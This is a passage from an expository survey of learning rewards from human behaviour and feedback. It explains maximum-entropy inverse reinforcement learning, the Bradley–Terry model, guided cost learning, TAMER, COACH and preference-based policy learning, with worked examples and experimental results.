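The drivers clearly cared about more than speed, and the learned weights captured some of their other preferences. Each additional road segment counts the same as 1.4 seconds of extra driving, which puts routes made up of many short streets at a disadvantage. The maximum-entropy model's advantage over the action model is only about one percentage point, though it is statistically significant. The gap is wider in the probabilities the models gave to the drivers' actual routes, which were nearly three times as high under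 the maximum-entropy model, on a geometric average. Nobody knew the drivers' true rewards, so the study measures only how well the models predict routes.

Ziebart and colleagues also used those probabilities to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. A taxi heading west is probably not going to the east side, because its route so far would be a very poor way to get there.

### From three routes to two

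The exponential model applies to any set of options with known rewards. Suppose three routes are worth −10, −11 and −13. Only the differences between rewards affect the probabilities, so we can add 10 to each and take exponentials to get e⁰ = 1, e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. Dividing by their total, 1.42, gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

If the third route is closed, the first has a probability of 1/1.37, or 0.73. For two options the formula becomes

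P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It converts the difference between two items' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. Researchers later used it to fit neural networks to people's comparisons, and direct preference optimisation, a method for fine-tuning language models, also uses it.

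Many versions of the model multiply the rewards by a number β that represents how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to take either route, and at β = 3 they take the better one 95 per cent of the time. Doubling β and halving the rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so choices alone can't determine both, and researchers usually fix one of them.

The model is known to give too much probability to options that have near-duplicates. Suppose the map lists the best route twice, differing only in where the driver changes lanes. Both versions are worth −10, so the route's total probability rises from 0.71 to 0.83, although the driver's real options are the same. This problem also weakens the objection to the action model, because if paths 1 and 2 separate only for the last fifty metres, a 50–25–25 split seems more sensible than three equal shares.

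### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating everything a person does around a robot as a choice of this kind. This requires the set of options the person had and a rule, called the grounding, that translates each option into robot behaviour. The grounding is necessary because rewards apply to trajectories, and a sentence or a button press is not a trajectory. The probability that the person chooses an option is then proportional to exp(β × the expected reward of the corresponding behaviour).

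| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Push on the arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned motion, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Off switch | Press it, or do nothing | Stay put from now on, or carry on as planned |
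| Spoken instruction | Every instruction that suits the task | Any trajectory that obeys the instruction |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

Considering the other instructions a person could have given can change what a robot should conclude. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Because they had that option, the calculation favours trajectories that go somewhere and stay dry.

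The shared formula also makes it easy to combine evidence. If the person's choices are independent once the reward is known, the robot can multiply their probabilities to learn the same reward from a demonstration and a later push. As β grows very large, each choice becomes a strict constraint that the chosen option must be at least as good as every other. Maximum margin planning used constraints of this kind.

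Jeon and colleagues also gave a reason for the exponential. If we assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some amount ε on average, and are otherwise as unpredictable as possible, the exponential formula follows, with a larger ε giving a smaller β. The derivation shows what to assume about people when little is known about their mistakes, but it isn't evidence that people make mistakes in this pattern.

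### Replacing features with a neural network

Ziebart's road map suited the method well because it had a finite number of segments and known connections. A robot arm moves continuously, and nobody can list all its possible trajectories or predict exactly what will happen when it touches a plate. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) dealt with both problems and replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network that takes the robot's state and outputs a cost, which is a negative reward.

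The obstacle is Z, the sum over all trajectories. Finn and colleagues estimated it from a sample. If the robot produces each trajectory τ with a known probability density q(τ), then Z is roughly the average of exp(−cost(τ)) / q(τ) over the sample. Random motions make a poor sample, because nearly all of them are terrible and tell the program little about the good ones. So the robot looks for good trajectories while it learns what good means:

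1. The robot tries the task several times with its current policy.
2. The program adjusts the network to lower the cost of the demonstrations relative to the robot's own attempts, giving more weight to attempts that the current costs make more probable.
3. Reinforcement learning moves the policy a small step towards lower cost, while keeping its behaviour varied.
4. The robot tries again with the new policy.

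A network with thousands of parameters can fit 30 demonstrations in many different ways. Finn and colleagues therefore penalised costs that change abruptly from one moment to the next. They also favoured costs that fall steadily during a demonstration, reasoning that a person placing a dish keeps getting closer to the goal.

Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a research robot with two arms. One task was to place a plate gently in a slot of a dish rack, and the other was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot located by camera. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm. The researchers had also tried writing a cost function for the plate task by hand, but the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

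The comparison method, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, also estimates Z from samples but doesn't improve them as it goes. The last column below shows the results when the researchers used the finished cost function to train a new policy for a new position of the rack or cup.

| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy method | Guided cost learning, policy trained along with the cost | Guided cost learning, finished cost reused |
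|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simple cost without hidden layers | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The robot learned delicate physical tasks from people without anyone designing features for the cost, and the pouring task needed the neural network. The drop from 84.7 to 34 per cent is less encouraging, because a reward is supposed to carry over to new situations, and the learned cost for pouring was reliable only near the motions the robot had practised. Finn and colleagues suggested keeping the policy and discarding the cost in such cases. They also tried learning costs directly from camera pixels, which failed because too many different costs fitted the demonstrations.

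### Imitation with a disposable reward

There may be little point in learning a cost function carefully if it will be discarded. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) showed that when any cost function is allowed and there is no regularization, inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy that visits every combination of state and action exactly as often as the expert does. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching is a looser version, in which the costs are limited to weighted sums of chosen features.

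Ho and Ermon therefore tried to match these frequencies directly, using a technique borrowed from image generation. A generative adversarial network has a generator, which produces fake examples, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Here the generator is the robot's policy, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the robot's state–action pairs from the expert's. The policy earns reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. In simulated physical control tasks, this approach clearly outperformed earlier imitation methods.

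Also in 2016, Finn, Christiano and colleagues proved in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that guided cost learning is a special kind of generative adversarial network. If the expert produces a trajectory with probability p and the policy produces it with probability q, the best possible discriminator outputs p / (p + q). An ordinary discriminator learns this ratio as a whole, but Finn and colleagues inserted the known q and let the discriminator learn only p, in the form exp(−cost) / Z. Training this discriminator gives the same updates as guided cost learning.

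The formula also shows why an ordinary discriminator makes a poor lasting reward. Once the policy matches the expert, p equals q and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so it rates all behaviour equally. In the special form, the best cost doesn't depend on the policy, so it remains useful after training. According to *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021), Fu and colleagues built on this adversarial approach to recover rewards that still work when the dynamics change. Paul Christiano, a joint first author of the equivalence proof, later led work on training reward networks from people's comparisons of short clips.

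### Mistakes that look like preferences

All these methods treat human error as noise around the best choice. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Under the exponential model, a driver who takes the same wrong turn every morning will appear to prefer the longer route, and more data will only strengthen that conclusion.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward, even if it is just one that ignores the reward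 and always produces the same behaviour.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest, but this doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Three absurd explanations come out among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and acts by fixed rules.
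- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he or she does at each moment.
- The person wants the opposite of that and is perfectly bad at getting it.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation needs extra information about which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Even if someone found the realistic explanation, reversing both its reward and its planner would give another of almost the same length, in which the person hates everything they seem to love.

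The proof depends on a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short, and the claim that realistic explanations are complex has been argued for but not proved. The basic point still seems right. Reward learning is still possible because every working method already makes an assumption about the planner. The exponential model with a positive β assumes that people tend towards what they want. This excludes a person who wants nothing but follows fixed rules and a person who is perfectly bad at getting what they want, but it still allows a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what they do. To rule that out, researchers also have to restrict the reward, for example to a weighted sum of a few features. If any of these assumptions is subtly wrong, watching more behaviour may never expose the error.

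Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, about what counts as a mistake or which rewards are plausible. People must already share many of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Other researchers have built particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into the model and inferred them along with the preferences. Asking people to compare options also helps, because the researcher can tell them to choose the better one. That makes the reversed explanation far-fetched, though people can still misjudge which option is better.

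### Options that the person never had

The exponential formula also requires a correct list of the options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they prefer flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

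Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on four small grids containing lava, giving the person and the robot different lists of possible routes. The error usually made no difference to the robot's final behaviour. They proved that the harm averages out to zero if the person would choose the same route from either list and each list is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. The worst results came when only the robot's list included the best route and the person's list included routes that the robot's lacked. In extreme cases the robot inferred the opposite of the truth, because the person's best available route looked like a deliberately bad choice.

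One answer is to err on the side of a short list of motions the user could have shown. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) consider someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The user wants the cup upright but can't control the arm well enough and spills some. A robot whose list includes every motion learns to spill coffee. Assuming perfectly rational users, Jonnavittula and Losey proved that a robot with too long a list can become certain of the wrong reward, whereas one with too short a list at worst learns nothing.

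The robot can't wait for users to show every motion they can make, because people avoid their worst motions when teaching. In one calculation, a user who could either tilt the cup or turn it right over had at most a 29 per cent chance of turning it over even once in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot instead generates alternatives by making the user's motions noisier or simpler. Most of these spill more coffee, so the robot infers that the user was trying to keep the cup upright. In simulations and a user study, this method inferred people's aims more accurately than assuming that they could make any motion. It would presumably misread a skilled user who wanted the cup slightly tilted.

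### Summed reward or regret

The standard model assumes that people compare two short clips of behaviour by adding up the reward in each. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people instead judge the quality of the decisions. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips add up to −2, so the standard model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, but most people would surely prefer the first.

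Knox and colleagues replaced the sum with regret, which measures how much a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the return from that point under the best policy. The clip that approaches the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other has −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting these into the Bradley–Terry formula, with lower regret counting as better, gives a 98 per cent chance that people prefer the first clip.

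Comparing clips by their summed rewards can also lead the learner to the wrong reward. Adding 2 points to every step raises the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing them cannot reveal the change. But the robot now gains a point per step instead of losing one, so its best policy is never to reach the goal. Researchers often avoid this problem by making every run equally long, so that the robot gets the same extra points whatever it does. Regret, by contrast, changes when the best policy changes. Knox and colleagues proved that a learner given unlimited comparisons based on regret can always recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one.

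To see which model fits people better, they taught volunteers the rules of a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards in dollars, and asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They scored each model by its average prediction error (cross-entropy). Giving each clip a 50% chance of being preferred scores 0.69, while summed reward scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. Both models leave much of people's behaviour unexplained, but regret predicts it noticeably better.

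With small sets of comparisons, the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model. With large sets, both models always did, but Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those comparisons, it did worse than acting at random. Regret is harder to use because V depends on the reward that the learner is trying to find. Knox and colleagues approximated V using a collection of policies prepared in advance, and left neural-network rewards to future work. Longer clips can also avoid this difficulty, because the two models make identical predictions if actions have predictable results and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

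## Learning from scores and corrections given while the robot acts

A person can also teach a robot by watching it learn and reacting to what it does. The simplest reaction is to press one button for good and another for bad. The robot can then treat each press as a reward and learn from it by ordinary reinforcement learning. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal tried this in a virtual kitchen, where a simulated robot added people's rewards to those of the task itself.

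The trainers used the buttons differently from how reinforcement learning assumes. Thomaz and Breazeal reported in *Teachable Robots* (2008) that people often rewarded what they hoped the robot would do next rather than what it had just done. They also praised more than they punished, and changed how they gave feedback as they formed an idea of how the robot learned. The robot learned faster when trainers had a separate way to point it towards an object. Later methods differ mainly in how they interpret a button press.

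### A press as a label for the last action

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, took a press to be a full verdict on what the machine had just done. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land badly already has in mind the trouble it will cause later, so the program doesn't need to work out long-term consequences for itself. It only has to predict the trainer's score, which is an ordinary supervised learning problem. Knox and Stone called their method TAMER, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". At each time step, the program does the following:

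1. It adds up the presses since the previous step to get a score h. If there were none, it goes straight to step 4, because the trainer may simply not be paying attention.
2. It compares h with the score that its model predicted, w·f, where f lists the features of the recent situation and action.
3. It corrects the weights: w ← w + step size × (h − w·f) × f.
4. It takes the action with the highest predicted score.

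In Tetris an action is the placement of a whole piece, so the trainer has time to judge each one. Knox and Stone also tested TAMER on Mountain Car, a simulated car that must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to get out. The car took an action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to score each one. TAMER therefore spreads the credit for each press over several recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the trainer meant each one. For the car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay between an action and the trainer's press was between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every value in that range equally likely. If a press comes just as a step ends, the latest action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each. The f in the update is the average of these actions' features, weighted by credit.

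The program doesn't explore at random. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, its predicted score eventually falls below that of another action, and the program tries that one instead. This works as long as the trainer can recognize a better action.

Nine people each used TAMER to train a Tetris-playing program, after practising on two others. By their third game, these programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The best comparable program that learned without a human trainer cleared about 5 lines at that stage and needed some 120 games to reach 50. But programs that searched directly for a good policy eventually did far better, and one cleared 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their program further. In Mountain Car, with 19 trainers, TAMER was ahead of a well-tuned standard algorithm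 for five episodes and roughly level with it afterwards. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

An agent can become more skilled than its trainer. *Deep TAMER* (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and had people train an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. The agent outperformed its trainers after 7 minutes of training and an expert player after 15. Standard deep reinforcement learning had failed to learn the game well after 50 to 100 million steps.

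In 2013, Knox, Stone and Breazeal's *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* applied TAMER to a physical robot called Nexi. Nexi could turn left, turn right, drive forward or stay still, and it chose among these actions based on the distance and angle of an object that the trainer moved around the room. Knox taught it five behaviours with a hand-held remote, changing only the feedback. Teaching it to go up to the object took 27.3 minutes of active training. The other four behaviours, which included keeping a conversational distance and turning away, took between 4.7 and 9.5 minutes each.

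Nearly all the failed sessions failed because what the trainer saw differed from what the robot had registered. Sometimes the object had left the range of the tracking cameras, so Nexi responded to its old position and the trainer punished the robot for it. Knox and colleagues added an alarm to fix this. Nexi also took a moment to start moving after choosing an action, so they made each action last at least 1.5 seconds. Simulations rarely have such problems. The study had only one trainer, who had also designed the system, so it shows that the method can work on a robot but not how well it would work for a customer.

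Bad actions are also harder to undo on a real robot, because it has to drive back to where it was. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* therefore proposed letting people score what the robot is about to do. This would also give people a proper way to reward future actions, as Thomaz and Breazeal's trainers had done even without one.

### Why praise can keep a robot from its goal

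TAMER chooses each action based only on the next score it predicts, which amounts to a discount factor γ of 0. Knox and Stone examined six earlier projects that trained machines with human rewards and found that all of them discounted the future much more steeply than is usual in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, they linked this to people's habit of giving more praise than punishment.

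Suppose a robot is one step from its goal, where the run will end. The trainer has been giving about 1 point for each good step, so finishing is worth 1. If pacing back and forth between two squares has earned an average of 0.1 points a step, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, pacing forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. The robot will keep pacing, and a better learning algorithm will only make it settle into pacing sooner. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. On a grid of 30 squares with a goal 19 moves away, two thirds of their trainers created at least one such loop.

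In 2013, Knox and Stone tried a simple remedy in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*. When the robot reached the goal, it went back to the start and its rewards kept adding up, so reaching the goal no longer prevented it from earning more praise. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy, so a trainer's general tendency to give positive rewards does no harm. Knox and Stone tested five discount factors with 20 to 23 online trainers each. Robots with γ = 0.99 now did at least as well as short-sighted ones.

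Of the 19 robots that trained successfully at γ = 0.99, which gives future scores nearly full weight, 18 could reach the goal from all ten test squares off the best path. When the researchers blocked that path, 9 of the 19 found another way. None of the robots with a γ below 0.9 did. These results are the main argument for treating human scores as rewards after all, because a robot that has learned what the goal is can find routes to it that the trainer never thought of.

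The remedy relied on a world small enough for the program to update the value of every square about 40 times per step. In larger problems, a program has to concentrate on situations near its current one. When Knox and Stone imposed this restriction, the robot took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 without it. They suspected that praise was again the cause. It had raised the values of squares the robot had visited, while the values of distant squares were still zero, so the robot stayed near its starting point.

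In an earlier success that looks like a counterexample, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues treated a person's key presses as ordinary rewards, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 (*Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, 2011). They wanted an artificial arm that its user could retrain without a clinic. Electrodes recorded muscle signals from the arm of one able-bodied person as they reached, relaxed and retracted on cue. The program learned to turn these signals into movements of a simulated elbow and wrist, while a person who could see the target position pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. After less than ten minutes of training, the simulated arm kept to its target angles most of the time, including on signals recorded on a different day.

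But each time step lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward half a second away counted for about 37 per cent of its full value, and a reward two seconds away for under 2 per cent. This made the learner very short-sighted in real time. Its task also had no final goal that it could avoid reaching.

### Praise that depends on what the robot usually does

TAMER assumes that a given action in a given situation deserves the same score whenever it happens. Knox and Stone had already doubted this, since trainers probably raise their standards as the learner improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested the assumption by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly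 for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same slightly roundabout route. Participants scored each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | What the third round amounted to | Mean score for its first step |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: straight through the green squares | An improvement | +9.8 |
| Alright: the roundabout route | No change | −18.3 |
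| Good: the shortest permitted route | A decline | −10.8 |

People rewarded or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a score is closer to an advantage than to a reward. The advantage of an action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the expected return from following the current policy straight away. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. For a learner that nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about +5. Once the learner has switched to the best one, the middle action's advantage is about −5. The advantage of an action also shrinks to zero as the learner comes to take it every time, which could explain why trainers tend to press less as training goes on (though they may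 just be tired).

The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, but people gave it the lowest average score of the three. They seem to have judged the dog partly against its past behavior and partly against what they wanted it to do.

The resulting algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), has no model of the trainer's scores. It changes the policy directly:

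θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ is the policy's parameters, α is a step size, f is the trainer's score, and the last term is the direction of change in θ that makes the action just taken more probable. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, and punishment makes it less likely. Many reinforcement learning programs use the same rule but get f from a "critic", a learned component that estimates whether things went better than expected. In COACH, the person replaces the critic. If the scores equal the advantage on average, the updates follow the gradient of the expected return, and the policy settles at a local optimum. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) later gave a proof of convergence for a variant that also credits earlier actions.

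MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. The trainer, a co-author of the paper, used a games controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. The program applied each score to what the robot had been doing 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to everything before that. The weight halved about every half second for +1 and −1, but took nearly four minutes to halve for +4, so the +4 button rewarded more or less the whole session.

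The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. For one of them, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave it a score of +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed to learn going to the cylinder and another behaviour that combined two skills.

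TAMER also forgot behavior it had learned, which shows the practical difference between the two readings. The trainer gave it a rapid burst of rewards for staying still when it saw the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this with a single press, it drove forward. TAMER's model had been predicting a large score for staying, and the one small reward lowered that prediction below the one for moving forward, whereas in COACH any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

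The comparison was not neutral, because the trainer knew COACH and used the strategies it was designed for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to neural networks and trained them from raw images in the game Minecraft. But scores are hard to reuse if they are read as advantages. Praise then means "better than what you usually do", so it goes out of date as soon as the learner improves. Learning a lasting reward from such scores would require knowing which policy the trainer had in mind when giving each one.

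### Small improvements to a planned motion

A robot can learn from a score that something was wrong, but not how to fix it. A correction provides both kinds of information and can be much easier to give than a demonstration, which requires a person to guide every joint of a robot arm smoothly from start to finish. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) asked people only for a trajectory slightly better than the one the robot had planned, an approach called coactive learning.

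Their robot was Baxter, a two-armed industrial machine, and its job was to move groceries across a checkout. It scored each possible trajectory y as w·φ(y), where the features φ covered such things as the object's tilt, the contortion of the arm, and the distance between a sharp object and a soft one. The user could look through the robot's top-ranked trajectories in a simulator and click on the first one that beat its favourite. Alternatively, the user could take hold of the arm, which the motors kept weightless, and move one point of the path. The robot then updated its weights:

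w ← w + φ(improved trajectory) − φ(planned trajectory).

In an invented example, the two features are distance from a vase and contortion of the arm. The robot plans a motion with features (1, 2), and the user drags the knife away from the vase, which gives (3, 3). The weights change by the difference, (2, 1). This raises the reward for keeping away from the vase, as the user wanted, but it also slightly raises the reward for contorting the arm. Later corrections have to remove such side effects.

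Jain and colleagues proved that the robot can learn from these small improvements, even if the user doesn't know what the best trajectory is. If each correction closes, on average, at least a fraction α of the gap between the planned trajectory and the best one, then after T corrections the robot's average shortfall is at most on the order of 1/(α√T), plus a term for corrections that close less than that. If a user closes a tenth of the gap each time, the bound is ten times as large as for a user who closes all of it, but it shrinks at the same rate.

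An expert rated 1,300 trajectories for 16 checkout tasks so that the researchers could measure how well each method ranked them, with 1 as a perfect score. Averaged over 20 rounds of feedback, coactive learning scored 0.89, compared with 0.57 for hand-written preferences and 0.45 for maximum margin planning, the method used to train Crusher to cross rough country. Maximum margin planning treats every example as the best possible, so successive small improvements contradict one another. Its low score is a reason not to train a method built for demonstrations on corrections, but it is not a fair test of how well the method learns from demonstrations.

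Five people from outside the project then trained the real Baxter on ten tasks. Each task took an average of about three clicks, two arm corrections and 5.5 minutes. They relied more on moving the arm as the tasks got harder. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the motions they had trained 3.8 on average and one another's 3.6, so their tastes hardly differed. A follow-up on two kinds of robot, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016), had users view motions in simulation first, because an untrained robot's early plans can be far from what anyone wants near people.

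### A push on the arm

In Jain's work, users corrected a plan and the robot did better the next time. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues wanted the robot to revise its objective during a task. In their example, a robot carries a mug too high above a table, and the person beside it pushes the arm down. A conventional controller behaves like a spring and returns the arm to its original path as soon as the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing until the mug arrives.

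Bajcsy and colleagues treated the push as evidence about the reward, using the exponential choice model. Working out exactly what each push implies would take far too long while the arm is moving, so they simplified. The program bends the rest of the planned trajectory smoothly in the direction of the push and takes the result to be what the person wanted. It then updates the weights,

θ ← θ + α × [Φ(bent trajectory) − Φ(planned trajectory)],

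where Φ adds up the features along a trajectory, and plans a new path at once. Apart from the step size α, this is Jain's rule, although Bajcsy and colleagues reached it from a probabilistic model of the person.

Ten people tried the system on a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. They had to make the arm keep the cup upright, keep it near the table, or keep it away from a laptop. Each person used both the learning robot and a conventional one. With the learning robot, they pushed less hard and for less time, and the motion came closer to the target. They rated the learning robot 5.1 on a seven-point scale for understanding how they wanted the task done, compared with 1.7 for the conventional robot. But they didn't find the learning robot any more predictable. One person said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

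The study's conditions favored the method. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had shown them the desired motion beforehand. The reward had only two features, speed and the one that needed correcting. With a dozen features, a push meant to lower the cup would also change its distance from the laptop and the person, and the robot would have to work out which of these features the person cared about.

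### The person's time

In all these experiments, someone stayed with the robot while it learned. That is practical for two minutes with a TurtleBot or five with a checkout robot, but it rules out most of what reinforcement learning is good at. Standard algorithms used 50 million steps to learn Bowling, which would take a year and seven months to watch without a break at one action a second. COACH stops learning when the trainer leaves, while TAMER can keep acting on its predictions, though these are least reliable in situations the trainer never saw. The solution was to fit a reward model to a modest number of human judgements and use it to train the policy without a person present.

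People still helped train robots in 2025, but more often by taking over the controls than by pressing a score button. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues trained robot arms on delicate assembly tasks in 1 to 2.5 hours per task. An operator took control when an arm got into trouble, and the program learned from these corrections and the robot's own attempts. A classifier that recognised success provided the reward, so nobody had to score the robot while it worked.

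Late that year, the company Physical Intelligence used operators' takeovers in a similar way to improve π*0.6, a large model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. The company trained a value function to estimate whether each of the robot's actions had gone better than expected, and counted the operators' corrections as good. This is an estimate of the advantage, which a person had supplied in COACH by pressing a button.

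## Learning a reward from comparisons of robot behaviour

To score or correct a robot, a person has to know what it should do. In swarm robotics, where many small, cheap robots do a job together, often nobody knows this for each robot. A designer may want the group to explore a building without the robots losing one another, but that goal doesn't specify how one robot should react to a wall on its left, so the designer can't write a reward for a single robot. Demonstrating one robot's part is no easier, because a person can't take its place and sense the world through only a few short-range sensors. But the designer can watch two runs and say which was better.

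Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, built a method that needs only this judgement. They compare the designer's problem to designing an ant so that the colony achieves a given task. They also wanted to do without a simulator. The cost of simulating a swarm grows faster than the swarm does, and real robots differ slightly from one another because of manufacturing tolerances, which makes simulations of them inaccurate. Their method repeats four steps:

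1. The robot runs a policy while the expert watches.
2. The expert ranks this run against the earlier ones.
3. A program fits a score to the whole ranking.
4. The robot tries out new policies on its own, rates them by this score, and picks one to show next.

Every run on show is one that the robot's body can perform. A human teacher's demonstration often isn't, because people and robots move differently.

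### From a ranking to a score

To score a run, the program needs a description of it. Abbeel and Ng described driving with features they chose themselves, such as the distance to the nearest car. A small robot without a simulator can't measure its distance from the goal or from other robots, so Akrour and colleagues used data that any robot can log, namely its sensor readings and motor commands at each time step. The program compares the record from each time step with a list of stored ones. If every stored record differs from the new one by more than a fixed amount in some sensor or motor, the new record starts a new cluster. The program then describes a run by the share of time the robot spent in each cluster. Nobody has to name the clusters, but one might correspond to driving fast with nothing nearby and another to turning beside a wall.

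A run's score is a weighted sum of these shares, w·u. A ranking support vector machine, a version of the standard classifier that learns from ordered pairs, finds the weights. It looks for the smallest weights, measured by ½‖w‖², that give each preferred run a score at least 1 higher than the run it beat:

w·u(preferred) − w·u(other) ≥ 1 − slack.

Kolter and colleagues had used the same kind of constraint for LittleDog's footholds, and the slack again allows for mistakes.

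Suppose there are two clusters and no slack. Run A spends its time as (0.6, 0.4), run B spends it as (0.2, 0.8), and the expert prefers B. The difference B − A is (−0.4, 0.4). The smallest weights that turn this difference into a score of 1 point in the same direction:

w = (−0.4, 0.4) / (0.4² + 0.4²) = (−1.25, 1.25).

Run A then scores 0.6 × (−1.25) + 0.4 × 1.25 = −0.25, and run B scores 0.75. An untried run that spends all its time in the second cluster, (0, 1), scores 1.25, so after a single comparison the learned reward already favours trying a run more extreme than either one the expert has seen.

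Akrour and colleagues call this score an estimate of the policy's return. The score is a weighted sum of the share of time spent in each cluster, so each weight acts as a reward for every step spent there. But the weights reflect only the runs compared so far, so a cluster's weight can rise early in training and fall later. For example, reaching the middle of a maze counts in a run's favour while the other runs are stuck at the entrance, but counts against it once others reach the end.

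### Searching for the next run

Each policy in their experiments was a neural network with 121 weights that turned readings from eight infrared sensors into two motor commands. To find a better policy, the program made seven random variations of the current best network, ran each on the robot, and kept the best. It repeated this several times before the expert saw anything.

The score alone would discourage the robot from exploring. Suppose the robot in the example spends half its time in a new, third cluster, with shares of (0, 0.5, 0.5). No comparison has involved the third cluster, so its weight is zero and the run scores only 0.625, even if that cluster is the goal. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a bonus for runs that visit different clusters from earlier runs. The bonus grows after a new run improves on the old ones and shrinks after a new run fails to.

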